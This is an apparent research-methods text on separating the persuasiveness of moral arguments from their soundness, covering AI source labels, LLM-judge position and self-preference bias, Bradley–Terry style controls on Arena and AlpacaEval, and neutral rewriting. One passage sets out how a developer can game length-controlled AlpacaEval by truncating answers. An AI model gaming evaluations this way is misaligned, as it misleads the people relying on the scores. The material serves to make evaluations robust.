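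Source labels mattered more for ethical advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked people whether Appiah's advice or GPT-4's was more useful. People chose GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases when they could see the sources (211 participants) and in 53.7% when they couldn't (212 participants). Both groups read the same advice, so the label accounts for the difference of about seven points. The choice between two good answers is often close, so a label may decide it even if it would hardly change anyone's opinion of a single message.

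Earlier results on AI labels are also mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. It also describes one by Böhm and colleagues in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice judged the author less competent but the advice no worse. In the experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or a human had written them. Since the effect is hard to predict and removing a label takes almost no effort, it makes sense to remove it every time.

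### Blinded ratings of moral advice

When raters don't know the source, they often prefer moral advice from AI. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) reported an early case in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's explanations of why an action was or wasn't wrong with undergraduates' explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* summarises two further experiments by Danica Dillion and colleagues. Meincke and colleagues also ran a pilot with MBA students, academics, clergy and online participants before their main experiment.

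| Experiment | Raters | Texts compared | Result with sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | 404 | ChatGPT and professional columnists, 50 questions | Raters found ChatGPT more balanced, complete and empathetic |
| Aharoni and colleagues | 286 | GPT-4 and undergraduates, 10 pairs | Raters preferred GPT-4 on 7 of 10 measures, with no significant difference on the others |
| Dillion and colleagues, first experiment | 501 | GPT-3.5-turbo and ordinary people | Raters slightly preferred the AI |
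| Dillion and colleagues, second experiment | 900 | GPT-4o and Appiah, 50 dilemmas | Raters preferred GPT-4o on almost every measure except nuance |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | 187 | GPT-4 and Appiah, 20 dilemmas | Those who chose between the two preferred GPT-4 57% of the time |

Blinding rules out the author's reputation as an explanation for these preferences, but not style. To reduce differences in style, Aharoni and colleagues chose the best answers from 68 students, corrected the grammar, and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were still a quarter longer on average (405 characters against 324). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the AI's advantage to its style, as its title indicates. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive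 language than Appiah, which they think explains part of its lead.

Meincke and colleagues went further and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. In their main experiment, participants who couldn't see the sources rated the two kinds of advice about equally, at around 5 out of 7. Even so, Terwiesch said in the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that crowdworkers who read quickly are more reliable than Appiah, who thinks about each case at length. His objection is strong if the ratings are meant to measure soundness, but the pilot partly addresses it because it used 17 experts, who were academics and clergy. Those who chose between the two kinds of advice preferred GPT-4's 55.5%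 of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

### Order, option names and hidden conditions

LLM judges can be very sensitive to the order in which answers appear. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, to compare pairs of answers in both orders. Each model changed its verdict on more than 45% of the pairs. One remedy is to count every reversal as a tie. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders keeps more information. For example, if a judge gives argument A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the order-free estimate is 65%, and coming first adds 15 percentage points to it.

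The names of the options can also affect ratings. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". A sample of the comparisons is therefore worth repeating with different names. Human raters would remember a pair if they saw it twice, so the usual approach is to show half of them one order and half the other.

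Raters should also not know what the study is testing. Meincke and colleagues showed the source to some participants and hid it from others, so that no participant saw both conditions. They also analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, which prevents researchers from choosing exclusions or statistics that favour their hypothesis. When a study compares an original argument with its rewrite, each rater should normally score only one of them, because seeing both would reveal the study's purpose.

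### Asking about convincingness and soundness

Many studies of moral arguments don't ask about soundness. Aharoni and colleagues asked ten questions, including which response people agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent or trustworthy. The question about rationality came closest to soundness, but none asked whether the premises supported the conclusion. The answers were similar enough across questions that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

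Better questions would follow the definitions:

- How convincing do you find this argument?
- Suppose all its premises are true. How strongly do they support the conclusion?
- Which premises, if any, do you think are false or doubtful?

A rater might find the florid hospital text very convincing and still notice, when answering the second question, that it never connects silence with deception. The question about convincingness should come first, because looking for gaps can change how convincing an argument seems. Even then, raters may answer both questions similarly based on a general impression, as the taxonomy's raters may have done with cogency and effectiveness. Giving the questions to different raters keeps one answer from influencing the other, but requires more raters.

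Small changes in wording can also make two conditions incomparable. Meincke and colleagues had a third group of participants who saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% among people who read the advice with its sources. But the people who read the advice were asked which advice was more useful, and the researchers acknowledge that this change in wording may explain some of the difference. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that reading good advice reduces distrust of AI.

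Questions for LLM judges should not call for a bare yes or no. In a study that PsyPost reports, models answering moral dilemmas had a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't have. Asking which of two arguments better supports its conclusion avoids this bias. If a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, half the judges can get a reversed version, in which "yes" and "no" swap meanings.

A rubric divides a broad question into smaller ones. In one prompt, Ocampo and colleagues defined each of the taxonomy's components for the dimension being judged and told the judge to consider which argument had more of each before giving a single verdict. This directs the judge to specific features and makes it harder to count warmth as logic. The judge may still not answer each question on its merits, and some rubrics, like MoReBench's, also score clarity.

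Telling raters to ignore style has a similar limit. The instruction makes clear what the score is for, and raters can follow it for features they notice, such as emoji. But they can't correct for an influence they are unaware of, and a smooth paragraph may seem better reasoned to them. The instruction may also lead conscientious raters to mark down a polished argument as a precaution. Even with Soumik's best prompt, the judges still preferred markdown. It is safer to use the instruction alongside editing or statistical correction than on its own.

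Finally, raters need a separate question about whether they agree with the conclusion. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had 230 people evaluate yes-or-no verdicts on moral and everyday scenarios, along with the reasons for them. The researchers asked separately about the verdict and the reasons, but averaged the two answers into one measure of agreement. Someone who accepted the verdict but rejected the reasons therefore got the same score as someone who did the reverse, although these are opposite results for a study of soundness.

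If researchers record raters' views beforehand, they can compare the scores that supporters and opponents of the conclusion give to the same argument. Suppose supporters of disclosure rate the hospital argument's logic at 6 out of 7 and opponents rate it at 3. The average would be 4.5 if the sample had equal numbers of each, but it would change with the mix. Asking for raters' views again afterwards shows how much the argument changed them, which may differ from how convincing raters say it was. The question asked beforehand should be one of several on different topics, so that raters don't feel they have to defend the answer they just gave.

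### Why hiding a name does not hide the author

Readers can often infer the source from the writing. After participants finished rating, Aharoni and colleagues told them that a chatbot had written one text in each pair. Participants then correctly identified the chatbot's text 71% of the time on average. When asked how the texts differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length.

Garcia and colleagues paid participants for correct guesses and got similar results with older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Accuracy was 64% for one model and 71% for its successor. Participants took long texts without typos or first-person pronouns as signs of AI. The word "appropriate" also revealed the models' answers, because the models tended to repeat it from the question. When the researchers had another model shorten the earlier model's answers and add typos, accuracy fell but stayed above chance,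 partly because the rewritten answers still used the first person less than human answers did.

Participants also agreed less with texts that they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but the participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they may instead have attributed arguments they disliked to a machine. Only randomly assigning the labels can separate the two explanations. When Gallegos and colleagues did this, the labels had little or no effect on persuasion.

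An LLM judge may favour its own writing without any belief about who wrote it, simply because it likes the style it produces. This is called self-preference, and it is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answers for good reason. Chen and colleagues deal with this by adding a bias term to the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is the true difference in quality, on the scale of θ, and *b* is the judge's bias towards itself, the judge prefers its own answer with probability

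P(own answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + *b*))

An unbiased judge would have *b* = 0. Chen and colleagues estimated such a judge's verdicts by combining those of several other models, then subtracted the resulting win rate from that of the judge being tested. In a check on 100 pairs, the combined verdict matched the human one 74% of the time, so it is a usable but imperfect standard.

They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competitors' answers in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2. If the two sets of answers were equally good, the judge would have chosen its own 68.7% of the time before the rewriting and 57.2% after, and *b* would have fallen from about 0.79 to 0.29. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, self-preference fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. A humorous style also reduced self-preference in two other models,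 but by less.

Style therefore seems to cause much of the bias in the small model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain the rest. For example, a model may accept a bad inference because it would have made the same one. Traces of the original style may also have survived. The evidence that rewriting preserved the content is limited to a plot of numerical representations of the texts' meaning, which could easily fail to show the loss of a word like "usually". Using a judge from a different model family, or several judges, is a sensible precaution even after restyling.

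Rewriting can also hide a human author's identity. Nature Asia reports that when Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had language models rewrite thousands of human texts, variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. This may obscure clues to who wrote a text, which helps blinding but hinders researchers who study those clues.

### Checking that blinding held

The check on blinding comes after all the ratings, because asking about authorship earlier would make raters think about it. It works best in two stages. Raters first answer an open question, such as "Who do you think wrote these texts?", which shows what they suspected while rating. They then choose between the possible sources, which shows whether they can identify the source from the writing.

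The two stages can give very different results. Before the reveal, only seven of Aharoni and colleagues' 286 participants said that any of the texts came from a non-human source, but most could pick out the AI's texts later. So blinding largely held during the ratings, although the possible authors listed were three groups of students and "some other source", which may have discouraged people from mentioning AI. The participants also seldom used chatbots, and frequent users would probably be quicker to suspect one.

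If the arguments come from two equally common sources, raters who guess the source at random will be right about 50% of the time. If 100 raters make one guess each, chance will usually produce between 40 and 60 correct answers, so 71 would be clear evidence that blinding had failed. A result of 50 would not prove that blinding had worked, because the true accuracy could still be close to 60%. When each rater makes several guesses, researchers should first calculate each rater's accuracy and then compare these accuracies with chance, because one person's guesses are not independent.

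Raw accuracy is misleading when the sources are not equally common. If AI wrote 80% of the texts, a rater who always answers "AI" will be right 80% of the time, even if they can't tell the texts apart. A better measure is the share of AI texts that raters attribute to AI, minus the share of human texts that they attribute to AI. A difference of zero means the raters can't tell the two apart. This measure requires texts from both sources. In the unlabelled group of Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. But an AI had written every message, so we can't tell from these guesses whether the readers could distinguish AI texts from human ones.

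If raters can identify the source, researchers need to find out whether beliefs about the source affect the scores. Comparing raters who guessed "AI" with those who guessed "human" won't show this, because their opinion of the argument may have influenced the guess. Researchers can instead give new raters the same texts with randomly assigned labels, and tell them the truth afterwards. If the labels barely change the scores, correct guesses probably didn't bias the original ratings much. If the labels shift choices by several points, as they did for ethical advice, the original ratings may be biased by a similar amount, and the texts need restyling before anyone rates them again.

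## Correcting scores statistically for length and style

Raters can still see an argument's length and layout after blinding, but a style control can correct for their effect after voting. AI leaderboards have done this since 2024 by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The method is suited to scoring authors who have each written many texts, but it can fail for single arguments.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

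The best-known version of this correction comes from Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the group LMSYS, and later became a company.

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two competitors' strengths gives the log-odds of a win, which is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Let β stand for strength on this scale (the θ of the earlier examples) and γ for the effect of a style feature. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds one term per feature:

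log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ × (style difference between A and B)

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A's answers have 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and B's have 200. LMSYS measures the length difference as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the token counts, which gives 100/500 = 0.2. If the length coefficient γ is 1.0, length accounts for 0.2 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, so length accounts for roughly half of A's lead.

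The coefficient of 1.0 has to come from the whole dataset, because A's answers are longer in every one of these votes.

For a whole leaderboard, the formula becomes

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

X has one row per vote and one column per model, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the rest. Z has one column per style feature, which gives the difference between the two answers on that feature. LMSYS used length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. A logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that make the recorded votes most probable.

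Dividing by a + b expresses the length difference relative to the answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales each feature to a standard deviation of one so that the coefficients can be compared. γ is then the change in log-odds for an advantage of one standard deviation, and β is a model's strength when the two answers don't differ on the measured features.

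In Arena's 2024 votes, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. An answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation therefore had 28% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. Each of the other features raised the odds by only 2–3%.

The regression can estimate these effects because each model writes many answers of different lengths. Zilinskas and colleagues explain, for their French data, that giving every model its own strength term keeps stable differences between models from counting towards the style effects. A model that is both excellent and wordy therefore does not by itself make length look valuable. The regression estimates the effect of length from how a model's results change when its answers are longer or shorter than usual, relative to its opponents'.

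The coefficients of individual features are less reliable than the features' combined effect, because long answers also tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. In the French data, the associations for headers and lists each shrank by about 60% once the other formatting features were included.

Controlling for style changed Arena's 2024 ranking considerably:

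| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The controlled ranking matched their experience better, which is weak evidence that this ranking was more accurate, since their experience may itself be biased.

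In the French data, controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Controlling for formatting alone dropped one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th. But adding length and language to the formatting controls raised the accuracy of predicting individual votes only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Small effects on single votes can still reorder a ranking when models are close and one has the same stylistic advantage in most of its contests.

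### Controls for tone and waiting time

Any measurable feature can become another column of Z. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which a language model sorted into five categories. The table gives the coefficients with and without the original four features in the regression.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
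|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive tone | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238). Emoji made almost no difference once tone was in the regression. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

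Without adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users asked for harshness, for example with "Roast me".

Some of the apparent effect of tone may come from correctness. LMArena's example of a negative answer scolds the user for a redundant detail in a puzzle about Sally's brothers, then says Sally has seven sisters when she has one. Its example of a neutral answer also fails the user's task. Voters could have rejected both answers for their mistakes, and the regression would have attributed some of those losses to tone.

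*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The paper follows Arena's method and uses the four original features, so tone does not seem to have been added to the standard control. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. A similar term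 could correct for an LLM judge's preference for whichever argument comes first, although comparing each pair in both orders is more direct.

Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival leaderboard called Showdown. While users are chatting with one model, the site asks them to compare that model's next reply with another's. The regression in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) controls for each reply's number of tokens, number of markdown elements and loading time. It also controls for which side of the screen the reply appeared on and whether it came from the model already in use.

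| Model | Rank without style control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. One such factor could be that the slower answers did involve more careful thought. Claude's extended-thinking versions, which respond more slowly, beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions, though there were too few such questions to affect the overall ranking much. Where extra thinking does improve an answer, subtracting the effect of loading time over-corrects the score.

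### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The original score was the model's average win rate, which models could raise by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

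They first fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

log-odds(model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x*) = (β_m − β_b) + φ_m × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d_x

- β_m − β_b is the difference in strength, as before.
- Δ is the difference in length on that instruction and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a lead of three as 0.995. Extra padding beyond that point changes almost nothing. The coefficient φ_m is specific to each model, whereas Arena uses one length coefficient for all models.
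- d_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ sets how much that difficulty matters for each model. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The second step is to set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted win probabilities over all the instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. Dividing the raw score by length would lose these properties.

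To test resistance to padding, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise as possible or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
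| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |

The control removed nearly all of Mixtral's gain from writing more and most of GPT-4 Turbo's, but Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 still gained about 12 points. Detailed answers may contain more useful information, so part of that gain could be deserved.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This suggests that the LLM judge had favored length more than human voters do. But Arena's voters like length too, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the new scores measure merit. Dubois and colleagues call the human ranking a "silver standard" for reasons like this.

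Controlling for length also gives developers a way to cheat. A developer could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the model would then lose when its answers were short, the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

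Their remedy is a weak penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength first and to length only where strength can't explain them. The penalty reduced the cheating score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and had almost no effect on honest models. A simpler method averages a model's win rate where its answers are longer than the baseline's with its win rate where they are shorter. This method was far easier to exploit, and the same trick gained 40.8 points under it.

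### Why the method fails for single arguments

A model on Arena has thousands of answers in many styles, but an argument in a study usually has just one text. Its style is then the same in every vote, so the regression can't separate the effect of its style from the effect of its strength.

Suppose argument *i* contains z_i emphatic phrases. Whenever *i* meets *j*, the style difference is z_i − z_j. For the whole dataset this means that Z = Xz, and substituting it into the formula gives

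Xβ + Zγ = Xβ + Xzγ = X(β + zγ)

The votes therefore depend only on the sum β_i + γz_i. If γ goes up by 0.5 and each β_i goes down by 0.5 × z_i, every predicted probability stays the same. More votes make the estimate of the sum more precise but can't separate strength from style.

The florid hospital text beat its plain version in 15 of 20 comparisons, which gives it a lead of 1.10. Either ornament has no effect and the florid text is the stronger argument by 1.10, or the two arguments are equally strong and ornament adds 1.10. Both explanations predict a win rate of 75%, so only someone who has compared the premises can know that the second is correct.

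Arena's formula for length, (a − b)/(a + b), can hide the problem because it is not exactly a difference between two fixed numbers. With arguments of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the second has an advantage of 0.333 over the first, and the third has the same advantage over the second. If these differences added up, the third would have an advantage of 0.667 over the first, but the formula gives 0.6.

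Software will estimate a length coefficient from the discrepancy of 0.067. But if the true coefficient is 1.0, the discrepancy changes a win rate by less than two percentage points, which would take thousands of votes to detect. Any other small departure from the Bradley–Terry model would look like an effect of length. Researchers shouldn't trust a coefficient that depends on this quirk of the formula.

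### Ways to separate strength from style

One solution is to collect many texts from each author and fit one strength term per author, as Arena does for each model. The regression can then estimate γ from the variation within each author's work. This ranks authors, but researchers can also correct single arguments by subtracting γz_i from each argument's ordinary Bradley–Terry score. However, authors may write more when they have more to say, in which case γ will include some merit and the scores will be over-corrected.

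A better solution is to write several versions of each argument, with the same reasoning in different styles, and make all the versions share one strength. For version *v* of argument *i* and version *w* of argument *j*, the model is

log-odds(*i*, version *v*, beats *j*, version *w*) = β_i − β_j + γ(z_iv − z_jw)

When two versions of the same argument are compared, β_i − β_j is zero and any preference is due to style. The hospital comparison therefore puts the effect of florid style at 1.10 in log-odds. The ordinary model predicted that the florid version would beat a third argument 86% of the time, a log-odds of 1.79. If the third argument is also written plainly, subtracting 1.10 leaves 0.69, or 67%, which is how often the plain version beat it.

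Researchers would need many arguments. Fifteen wins out of 20 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 53% and 89%, so this one comparison gives only a rough estimate of the effect. To measure the effect of each feature, researchers would also have to vary the features separately. If every florid version is also longer, the votes can be used to estimate only the combined effect of ornament and length. And if a rewrite drops a premise or a qualification, the versions differ in strength, and the lost merit will look like an effect of style.

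If no more texts or versions are available, the remaining option is to assume a prior for the strengths. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, whatever the argument's style. This adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared strengths. The penalty pushes the regression towards explaining wins by one style coefficient shared by all the arguments instead of by many separate strengths.

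Four invented arguments show what this does. The long ones have an average score of +0.6 and the short ones −0.6. (The penalty would also shrink all the scores slightly towards zero, which the table ignores.)

| Argument | Length | Ordinary score | Score with a prior on strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| B | Short | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| C | Long | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | Long | +1.1 | +0.5 |

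The prior attributes the whole difference between long and short arguments to length, which drops C from second place to last. The ordinary scores fit the votes equally well, so the drop comes entirely from the prior. In effect, the calculation regresses the ordinary scores on style and keeps the residuals. If long arguments in the collection really are better on average, the prior over-corrects.

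If the regression instead penalises the style coefficient γ, as Dubois and colleagues do, and each argument has only one text, it sets γ to zero and returns the uncorrected scores. AlpacaEval avoids this because each model answers 805 instructions, which provide evidence about the effect of length. With one text per argument, the choice of penalty determines whether the regression attributes differences in ratings to strength or to style, so researchers who use a prior should report the scores under several priors.

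### Unmeasured features, average effects and observational votes

Even with enough texts, a control corrects only for the features in Z. None of the leaderboards above controls for hedges, although cautious wording lowered papers' scores from LLM reviewers more than confident wording raised them. A control designed for chatbots could therefore correct for a careful moral argument's length and layout but still leave it at a disadvantage. Adding hedges to Z would be risky, because a word like "usually" may be part of the claim rather than its style.

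The regression also has no variable for the quality of individual answers, only for each model's average strength. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. Voters who choose it because it is right will raise the length coefficient, so the regression will over-correct for length.

Another difficulty is that γ is an average over all the topics and voters in the dataset, so coefficients from one setting may not apply in another. LMArena (2025) did find that its style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Huang and colleagues estimated style coefficients for their own experiment, in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model and people compared the chatbots in two rounds of blind votes. The brackets give 95% intervals.

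| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The coefficient for lists was much larger in both rounds than on Arena. The length coefficients were compatible with Arena's, but their intervals were wide because the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. A study of moral arguments would often have fewer. Researchers would then have to choose between imprecise coefficients from their own data and Arena's precise ones, which describe how people vote on chatbot answers.

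Adjusting scores for style can decide which chatbot wins. In the first round, a chatbot that NVIDIA had trained from the same starting model scored 1,182 points, ahead of the best agent-trained one at 1,161. With style control, the two were almost level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

The second round also shows how hard it is to interpret a controlled score. With style control on, one agent's chatbot went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The short answers may have left out things that people needed, in which case the gain was real, or a single coefficient may not fully correct for such a large change in length. The benchmark results don't favour either explanation, since changes in the ten chatbots' benchmark scores had no clear relationship with changes in their human ratings.

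All these votes are observational, because nobody randomly assigned the length or style of the models' answers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Researchers who study arguments can run such trials more easily than the operators of a leaderboard can. If they write the versions themselves and randomly decide which one each rater sees, differences between authors can't explain the effect of style, provided that the versions make the same argument.

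## Rewriting arguments into a neutral register before judging

Language models can cheaply rewrite every argument in a study in the same plain register, so that raters judge the rewrites instead of the originals. This works even when each author has written only one text, a case where statistical correction fails. However, models often change an argument's content when they rewrite it, so most of the effort goes into checking the rewrites against the originals.

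### The procedure

1. List the argument's conclusion, premises, inferences and qualifications. If a step is missing, record the gap and leave it open.
2. Rewrite every argument with the same model and the same instruction, including arguments that are already plain. Otherwise the model's own habits become a new difference between the arguments.
3. Check each rewrite against the list in both directions. The rewrite shouldn't omit or weaken anything on the list, and it shouldn't claim anything beyond it.
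4. Show the original and the rewrite to readers in random order, without saying which is which, and ask whether either makes a claim that the other doesn't. These readers should not also rate the arguments.
5. Discard or redo the rewrites that fail either check, and report how many failed and why.
6. Have different raters judge the originals and the rewrites. Someone who has read the florid version may still be thinking of it when they score the plain one.

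The scores of the rewrites are the controlled scores, and the difference between them and the original scores shows how much the original styles added or took away. Discarding failed rewrites can bias the sample. The model has more chances to make a mistake when an argument has many hedges, so careful arguments may be discarded most often. Rewriting those arguments by hand keeps them in the sample.

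The instruction to the model could read:

> Rewrite this argument in plain, unemotional prose. Keep the conclusion, every premise and every inference. Keep every word that limits a claim, such as "usually", and every statement of duty or permission, such as "must" or "may". Do not add reasons, examples or connecting steps, even if the argument needs them.

### Three rewrites of the hospital argument

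For the florid hospital text, the list from step 1 is short:

- Premise: patients trust hospitals.
- Premise: patients have a right not to be deceived, and hospitals must respect it even when that is awkward.
- Conclusion: hospitals must disclose every error, including harmless ones.
- Gap: nothing connects silence about an error with deception.
- Qualifications: none.

The list leaves out "Every decent person already knows this" because it expresses certainty without giving a reason. Someone else might read the sentence as an appeal to common opinion and list it as a premise, so a second person should check the list before rewriting starts.

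A faithful rewrite would be:

> Patients trust hospitals. They have a right not to be deceived, and hospitals must respect that right even when it is awkward. Therefore, hospitals must disclose every error they make, including errors that harm no one.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, and this is now easier to see. A second rewrite repairs the argument:

> Patients trust hospitals. They have a right not to be deceived, and hospitals must respect that right even when doing so is awkward. A hospital that keeps quiet about an error deceives its patient. Therefore, hospitals must disclose every error, including errors that harm no one.

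The third sentence is the disputed premise that the author never stated. A rater who praises the logic of this version is praising the model's work. A repair can be much harder to spot. If the model changed "a right not to be deceived" to "a right to know what happened", silence would violate the right directly, and the model would have filled the gap in the argument without adding a sentence.

The florid text has no qualifications to lose, so the example of damage starts from a more careful version, which includes the missing premise:

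> Patients have a right not to be deceived. Letting a patient go on believing that nothing went wrong is usually deception. So hospitals should usually disclose harmless errors.

A model that tidies this up might write:

> Patients have a right not to be deceived. Letting a patient go on believing that nothing went wrong is deception. So hospitals should disclose harmless errors.

Without "usually", the argument is open to counterexamples such as the late vitamin tablet, yet LLM judges may score it higher because the hedge is gone. The rewrite would then widen the gap between the argument's persuasiveness and its soundness.

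Two questions detect these changes:

| Rewrite | Could someone accept the original list but reject part of the rewrite? | Could someone accept the rewrite but reject part of the original list? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No | No |
| Adds "A hospital that keeps quiet about an error deceives its patient" | Yes | No |
| Drops "usually" | Yes | No |
| Softens "must disclose" to "should consider disclosing" | No | Yes |

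It isn't enough to check in one direction, by asking only whether the rewrite still covers everything on the list. The repaired version would pass because it omits nothing, but the damaged one would also pass, because saying that something is always deception implies that it is usually deception.

### What models change when they rewrite

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied how language models change arguments when asked to improve them. They applied 57 measures to rewrites of student essays and very short argumentative texts, focusing on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

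- **Length:** The models shortened the essays by about 5–37% on average but lengthened the very short texts by about 40%.
- **Sentences and words:** Llama merged sentences between three and eight times per essay on average, and used more long words.
- **Premises:** The essays lost between 2.5 and 8.9 premises on average. But the software counted sentences that contained premises, so merging two premises into one sentence lowered the count even if both survived.
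- **Additions:** When an essay cited sources, Llama sometimes invented more of them. It also added headings to paragraphs.
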